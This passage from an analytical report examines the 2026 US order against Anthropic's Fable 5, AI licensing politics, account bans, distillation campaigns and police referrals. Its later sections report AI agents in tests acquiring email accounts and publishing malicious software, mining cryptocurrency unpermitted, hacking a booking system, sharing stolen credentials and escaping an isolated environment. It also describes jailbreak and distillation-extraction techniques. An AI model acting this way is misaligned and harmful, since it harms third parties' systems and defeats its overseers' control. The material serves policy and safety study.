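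The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud host and largest outside investor. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on whom Amazon told first. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says the researchers went to the Commerce Department instead of Anthropic. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, says Amazon reportedly went to Anthropic first.

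*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair it, and that it had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later ran the same test on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every one produced the same exploit code. If those tests were fair, the order did very little to reduce what hackers could do.

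Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and a Commerce Department testing centre had approved it. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but users are now told when this happens, which they were not during the silent downgrades of early June. The order also had a lasting effect, because Anthropic promised the government access to future models before release.

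### What the order required and what Anthropic chose

The order required Anthropic to cut off Europeans unless it obtained a licence from the Commerce Department, although some reports blamed the company for cutting them off. Anthropic itself chose to cut off Americans too. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

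The order covered organisations incorporated abroad and anyone, anywhere, who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. An American living in Paris could legally have kept using Fable 5, and so could a French citizen with permanent residence in Chicago. But Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered few users, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. With hundreds of millions of users and only hours to act, it probably had no other reliable way to comply.

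That excuse weakened over the following weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Anthropic could therefore serve part of its market once it knew who the customers were and the government agreed.

If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans throughout. Providers that expect more orders like this one therefore have a reason to collect more identity documents. But an order that affects only foreigners is easier for a government to issue, because few voters notice it.

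### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found its legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreigner.

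Under export law, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who gives secret source code to a French colleague in California, for example, may need a licence. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's code or parameters. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as outside these rules, which is the reason for the House's bill on remote access.

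Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory with enough of the model's answers could copy the model through distillation. The Harvard essay objects that the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from one to something like its source code.

Rozenshtein considers a better argument for the government. Export law also controls information needed to build certain items, and an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack might qualify. But this argument would justify blocking only those particular answers. To justify blocking all answers to foreigners, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

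The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide whether the directive was lawful. The directive's legal support was doubtful, but it was as effective as a legally sound order would have been because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that it did this at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Two White House offices made the request, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that about 20 partners would get access and that the government was approving them "customer by customer".

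Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its decision voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This has some support, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). But OpenAI made its final decision two weeks after the government took Anthropic's best models off the market. Altman had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

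The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Nobody lost a tool they already depended on, so the delay did far less damage than the order against Anthropic, which interrupted the work of banks and hospitals without notice.

### A voluntary framework or a licence

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events created a licensing system without a law. He made the argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and again in October in the legal publication Lawfare. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. Developers also have a reason to take part, because they know what happened to Anthropic.

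People with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the June order would produce involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

The government says companies take part by choice, and the text of the executive order supports this. However, the order denies only that its own section authorises a licence. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic ten days after the order, so it didn't break the order's promise, but its action gave companies a strong reason to volunteer.

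Sacks had reportedly feared this outcome. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he telephoned Trump in May and got the signing of an earlier draft of the order cancelled, after raising concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and warned that without an orderly process, officials would overreact in the first crisis. The events of June fit their warning fairly well, although by then Trump had signed the order and the agencies were still designing the framework.

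An official said in August that the White House's AI framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for cheaper open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

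When Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. "Licensing" is a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6, since a finished product waited for official approval. While the rules are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the term also fits the later system.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tried to restrict how the government used Claude. It supplied the model to the Defense Department for use on classified systems and wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to agree to this, and at the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

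In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, because defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another procurement law while it heard the case. Neither ruling was final. In August the administration was still fighting in court to keep the designation, according to the Center for American Progress.

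The dispute makes the government's stated reason for the June order harder to believe. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, since Amazon's report gave them a separate reason to act. But a government that wanted people to believe it was acting for safety would have published a standard and applied it to OpenAI too.

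Anthropic's refusal constrained the military much less than one would expect from the argument over it, because OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost immediately. Altman said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, while accepting more of the Pentagon's approach to writing those limits. A developer's usage policy can stop a government only if no other capable supplier will accept the work.

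OpenAI now claims more formal control over national-security and law-enforcement uses. Its November 2026 rule requires approval for them but left existing permissions in place, so it probably changed little for the Pentagon and matters more to new customers, such as a foreign police force. Although the rule is public, it moves the decision into private negotiations, so citizens can't easily find out what OpenAI has approved, just as they can't read the White House's framework.

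### Microsoft's three cut-offs

In 2025 Microsoft, as a cloud host and software supplier, faced the same conflicts. A government played a different role in each.

The first case concerned the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services but denied ever suspending service to the court, so reports that it cut off the whole court are wrong.

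In July Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, pointing out that neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled. The EU had not sent Microsoft an order about Nayara's email, so Microsoft seems to have interpreted the sanctions cautiously and then changed its mind. Acquirers behave in much the same way when they drop a merchant to protect themselves from Mastercard.

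In the third case, Microsoft acted against a state. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept its other contracts with the country. Unit 8200 had reportedly already begun moving the data elsewhere.

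Nayara got its services back by going to court in its own country, and Unit 8200 could move its data. Khan had neither option against American sanctions and had to find another email provider. The harm from a cut-off depends more on whether the target can go to court or switch suppliers than on whether it is a state.

### Regional exclusions

Many people lose access because of where they live. On 1 October 2026, Claude users in Russia began reporting bans, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). In its emails, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. One of them was an executive at the Russian technology company Yandex. Another had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Anthropic had reportedly banned several hundred accounts in Russia in May,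 and users in Hong Kong who connected through VPNs reported similar bans.

Neither Russia nor Hong Kong is on Anthropic's list of supported places, so these bans were probably correct under its rules. American sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, and a company might reasonably refuse the whole country to be safe. Hong Kong faces no comparable general ban on chatbots, which suggests that Anthropic excluded it mostly by choice. The Moscow Times linked the new strictness to Anthropic's dispute with Chinese developers. In that dispute, the company's commercial interests align with American policy.

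Exclusion by location applies to people regardless of what they do or believe. A Russian programmer who opposes the war loses access to Claude, as does one who works for the army, and an appeal won't help someone who actually lives in Russia.

### A quick lever or an elected check

Critics of the June order see providers as a way for the government to bypass the law. While the remote-access bill was still before Congress, the Commerce Department got much the same result with a letter, because Anthropic could already cut off every user. Conner worries about what a president could do with such control in secret. One party's national committee might get the best model before an election while the other had to wait, or a company in which the president's family had invested might get approval before its competitor.

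The other reading is that elected officials should be able to overrule a company that decides alone whether its product is safe to sell. Anthropic accepts this in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, provided it came with outside assessment and protection against favouritism. Conner concedes that the order may have been legitimate. Some critics say that Anthropic provoked it. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times finding that about 5 in every 1,000 words the company published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times the rate at OpenAI. This does not show that officials acted because of Anthropic's warnings.

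The disagreement is therefore mostly about procedure, and on procedure the critics have the better case. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and officials applied no published standard. The Commerce Department answers to an elected president, but voters and judges can't check a decision whose reasons they never see. Judge Lin could restrain the Pentagon because its reasons were public enough to examine. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The government could still act almost as fast, since officials could restrict a model first and explain soon afterwards.

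### How banks and governments abroad responded

*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, published by Risk.net, reports that foreign banks are using more providers, partly because they fear another sudden withdrawal like the one in June and partly because costs are rising. It also reports that some European regulators have privately raised concerns about dependence on a few companies.

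Switching between American developers gives customers limited protection from government restrictions. A bank in Frankfurt that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in mid-June would have found OpenAI's newest model limited to partners that Washington had approved. Older models from both companies stayed available, which may be enough for most banking work. For protection from the American government, the bank would need a developer outside the United States or an open-weight model on its own machines. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

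Institutions had begun making similar choices before the order. After Khan lost his email, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative.

The American framework could also limit foreign governments' ability to test models for safety. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Conner reports that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British officials may have to rely on the US government's judgment of systems that British banks and hospitals use.

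## Whether cutting off access stops deliberate misuse

Providers often cut off access, on their own or on government orders, to stop someone from doing harm with AI. They do catch people attempting this, but it is harder to establish how often a ban stops them, because providers rarely see what someone does after losing an account.

### Who the bans catch

Some of the best evidence comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the users' activities with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the users (560) had developed malware with Claude's help. Only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked machine to others on the same network. Most of these users therefore seem to have used AI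 to prepare attacks, and far fewer to carry them out.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Multiplying the points would have given a score of zero to a user with working malware but no known victim. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

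Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so the sample probably contains few people whom Anthropic caught early or who hid their purpose well. The researchers didn't follow the users after the bans.

Case reports give a better idea of what a ban changes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and contacted victims and the authorities. The warnings may have helped more than the bans, because a company that knows about a theft can cancel its stolen passwords, which makes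 them useless even if the thieves switch to another AI provider.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the users had mainly asked ChatGPT for social media posts linking to the institute's website, which they had made without ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

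The ban kept the campaign from writing copy with OpenAI's models, but another model or a person could do the same work, and OpenAI didn't report that the campaign had stopped. Publishing the case probably hurt the campaign more, since it gave readers and social networks a reason to distrust the institute.

In an earlier case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. If the status reports were genuine, the operations were already under way and could continue without ChatGPT. The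 ban also ended OpenAI's view of them, a drawback of closing any account that reveals its owner's plans.

### How much time a ban removes

How much bans reduce misuse depends on how quickly offenders return. In a simple model, an offender is active for *D* days before the provider detects and bans them, then needs *R* days to start again with a new account. Over many cycles, bans reduce the offender's active time by a fraction *R*/(*D* + *R*).

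| Days before detection | Days before return | Active time removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 | 6% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 91% |

Banning someone achieves very little if the provider takes a month to detect them and they return with a new account in two days. The provider could do much better by detecting them sooner or by making new accounts harder to get, for instance through identity verification.

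Some of Anthropic's cases resemble the first row. Hackers used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One of the virologists had sought help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform's operator regained access "within days".

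The model assumes that offenders always come back. If one in five gave up after each ban, the average offender would be active for five 30-day periods, or 150 days in total, however quickly they returned each time. A modest chance of discouraging someone can therefore matter more than a longer gap between accounts. But the provider can't easily tell an offender who has given up from one who has moved to a competitor or is using an account it hasn't found.

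Counting days also treats every day of misuse as equally harmful. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, the hackers began bulk theft within hours of first gaining access, so even a ban on the third day would have come too late for that victim. Filters that block individual requests can act in time if they detect that a request is harmful.

### Tumbler Ridge

Closing an account may do nothing to prevent violence that barely depends on AI. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police.

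About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police about a user's posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to report them, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided against contacting the police.

On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the dead were children, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), an article by Edelson, a law firm seeking clients among the victims' families.

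In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed that the perpetrator had used a second ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the perpetrator's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The ban had therefore failed even to keep the perpetrator off ChatGPT. The conversations on both accounts are still not public.

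#### OpenAI's reasons and its new rules

O'Leary wrote that reviewers in June had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before going to the police. She also stressed the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. According to The Standard, OpenAI limits its alerts to imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

There are serious reasons to be cautious about reporting users to the police. OpenAI has pointed out that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts. A novelist or a frightened teenager could write much of what a future killer would write. A visit from armed police can be dangerous. If people expected ChatGPT to report them, some who were struggling with violent thoughts might stop discussing those thoughts and miss a chance to be directed to help.

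OpenAI has nevertheless relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to treat a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and regular reviews of the thresholds at which software flags violence.

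OpenAI began revising the criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If it had rechecked accounts already banned for violence, it might have referred this one in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. It would take little work, because OpenAI has already picked these accounts out from hundreds of millions.

Sam Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April (Fortune, 2026). On 21 September, British Columbia announced that it had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leaders refused. The province argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack.

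No court has tested these allegations. The police would have had eight months to act, but whether they would have found grounds to intervene depends partly on the chat records, which OpenAI has refused to give the province. The victims and their families have also sued in California. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss dozens of their claims and argues that they belong in British Columbia because the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

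#### What police referrals have achieved

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company claimed the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't disclose how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to including these figures.

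A man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean-language report (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A ban alone would have ended his access to ChatGPT without alerting the police to his plans.

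A second case is harder to assess. Brazilian police arrested a farmer and accused him of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators would need the replies to judge, for example, whether he was using ChatGPT to write fiction or whether its replies had encouraged him.

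A wrongful referral can therefore harm someone far more than a wrongful ban, which is a good reason to have trained people examine each case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing material. More reviewers would reduce both missed threats and needless referrals, whereas lowering the threshold for referral without adding reviewers would miss fewer threats but lead to more needless referrals.

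Anthropic also refers users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Bans are also hard to enforce against a company with money and thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. The three companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

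That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Individual prompts also looked harmless. One that Anthropic gives as typical is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Many shared payment methods and sent variations of the same prompt at coordinated times, targeting the same narrow skill. Anthropic matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced others to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

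Bans did little to stop this misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that when it closed one account, another took its place. If a replacement account cost $5 and lasted for 700 exchanges, bans would add less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. To add ten cents per exchange, Anthropic would have to ban each account within 50 exchanges.

By September Anthropic had disclosed further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported for three companies in February. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but the campaigns continued despite the bans.

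Anthropic also has an interest in how people see these campaigns, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports American controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check its evidence about who ran the accounts.

#### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It also shares technical clues with other developers and cloud hosts. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic may require the holder to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail.

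Anthropic has also made it harder to train other models on Claude's outputs. Claude's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable material for this training, so users now get a summary of it. Classifiers look for attempts to extract the full reasoning, and a safeguard introduced with Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to extract it.

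Some evidence suggests that safeguards like these work better than bans. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker, and they still got useful material there.

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025. Several of its controls should make large distillation campaigns harder, including identity checks on developers, limits on paid accounts per device and a new rule that intermediaries must get its approval. The approval rule could matter most if resellers remain the main route to American models, but only if OpenAI can also shut down resellers that never apply.

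### Where banned users go

Sceptics argue that bans mostly move misuse elsewhere. Zhipu's switch and the virologists' platform both support this view. After the May bans, the platform's operator changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Some of the platform's users still reached Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements, so Anthropic can't search their text afterwards.

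Many offenders were already using several AI suppliers. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude wrote messages as invented people, while other companies' models made pictures and suggested replies. Over two weeks in April, at least 25,000 people talked to these characters. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other developers what it had found. Such warnings are probably the best available response to offenders who move between American providers, though they can also lead other companies to repeat one company's mistakes.

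Misuse is also harder to stop when the offender uses stolen credentials, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Banning the account punishes the victim of the theft, and the thief, who pays nothing for the access, may have other keys ready. Some criminal groups steal keys and sell them to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. One group advertised cheap Claude access, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

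#### Open-weight models

An offender can avoid providers altogether by using an open-weight model, and can often remove its safeguards. How much this weakens bans depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the ones that providers control. If the lag were six months, a ban from the best model would keep its current capabilities from an offender for only about six months, until a freely available model matched them.

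The lag varies by task. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's mostly open-weight Kimi family, also produced the exploit code that led to the government's order against Fable 5, so there was no lag on that task.

The offenders' behaviour, however, suggests that the best closed models were still worth some trouble to reach in mid-2026. Hackers steal keys to use Claude, and virologists reach it through covert resellers. Stolen keys have other attractions, since they are free and hide the thief's identity, but Moonshot's conduct is fairly strong evidence. The company has its own models, yet over ten days it sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, which it would hardly have done if Kimi were just as good.

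Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may narrow the gap. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when those answers contain little about either subject. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes its parameters, people Anthropic has banned could get some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

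#### What displacement costs the offender

Blocked users who switch to a worse alternative are still held back. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked such questions, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic's own estimate is that they provided mainly clerical help, which fits the known limits of those models.

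None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Their safeguards may have kept hackers away, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

A ban is least effective when the task is easy, because the user can switch to another provider. A scammer who needs fluent messages can get them from almost any model. Someone attempting a task that only the best models can do has fewer alternatives, so a provider's refusal can still make a difference for as long as its model stays ahead.

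### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

Filters can't block misuse in traffic they don't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed such a gap in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

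A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking as well as the logging of suspicious requests, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, many of them inadequately. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone seeking to misuse its models could probably have got a job with one of these companies.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately sought dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

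This suggests that the gap did little damage, though the search relied mostly on one model's judgment and could have missed someone who spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. It is more worrying that Anthropic overlooked the missing filters for almost a year and, during that time, published a risk report that didn't consider these platforms. The company concluded that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

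Anthropic soon had a second example on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic learned about the problem only through an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes.

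## Whether providers could stop a runaway agent

People whom providers ban can open new accounts or switch to another model, but a runaway agent would have to do this itself. In 2026, models from four leading developers got into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents provide some evidence of how quickly people notice such intrusions and what stops them.

### What an agent needs to keep running

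An agent needs a model, computers, money and network access. The model chooses each step, so an agent on a hosted model can act only while the provider keeps answering its requests. The program that carries out the model's instructions may run on a rented machine, which a cloud host can switch off, or on the user's laptop. Banks, card networks and the account's owner can cut off the agent's money. An internet provider can disconnect it, and any website can block it.

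Losing one of these stops an agent only if it can't find a substitute. In one test, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish software on PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python, and needed an email address to register. The first email service it chose required a phone number, and the model tried several ways to get money for one. They all failed, but it then found a free email service and registered. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) reports that another agent, built by a team affiliated with Alibaba, started mining cryptocurrency without permission during its training and set off security alarms.

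Cutting off the model also does not stop the effects of what the agent has already done. The software that Mythos 5 published was malicious, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Refusing the model's next request would not have removed the software, which PyPI's own security system took down.

### Who would notice and who could act

An agent running on its operator's own account is probably the easiest to stop. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it hacked a system to do so. An operator may not notice a hack like this, because the agent is trying to do what they asked. The victim may notice the intrusion but not know which AI company to contact. The provider has the best chance of recognising the problem because it receives every request,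 and it can block the account. Once alerted, the operator can close the program.

If the agent uses stolen credentials, their owner may notice first, from an unexpected bill, and can usually revoke the key without asking anyone. But discovering and revoking a stolen key can take a long time. Hackers used one stolen Anthropic key for about three weeks. An agent may also have several keys. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent found login credentials for 14 users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a single public dataset, and shared them with other agents. Revoking one user's credentials would have left 13 others available, while revoking them all would have interrupted the work of innocent users.

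An agent can also run on an open-weight model on rented cloud servers, where the model's developer has no control over it. Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, the host would act as a verifier and check billing and traffic data, but a busy agent may look the same in those data as an ordinary AI service. The host would most likely learn of the agent from a victim who had traced an attack to the host's machines and complained. It could then do more than a model developer could, because switching off the machines would remove the model, the program and the network connection together.

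That remedy fails if the agent has copied itself elsewhere. *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that follows such capabilities, lists an experiment by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. They built an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by itself, and released it in a closed test network of 33 machines. The worm did its reasoning on hijacked machines with AI chips, so it didn't need a provider's hosted model. On a real network, each machine's owner would have to remove it.

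### An agent inside a developer's own systems

An agent that a developer is training or testing has no customer account to ban, and it often runs without the filters that apply to customers. Until it reaches someone else's computers, only the developer can notice it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, there had been warnings for weeks. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May, and late that month a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access.

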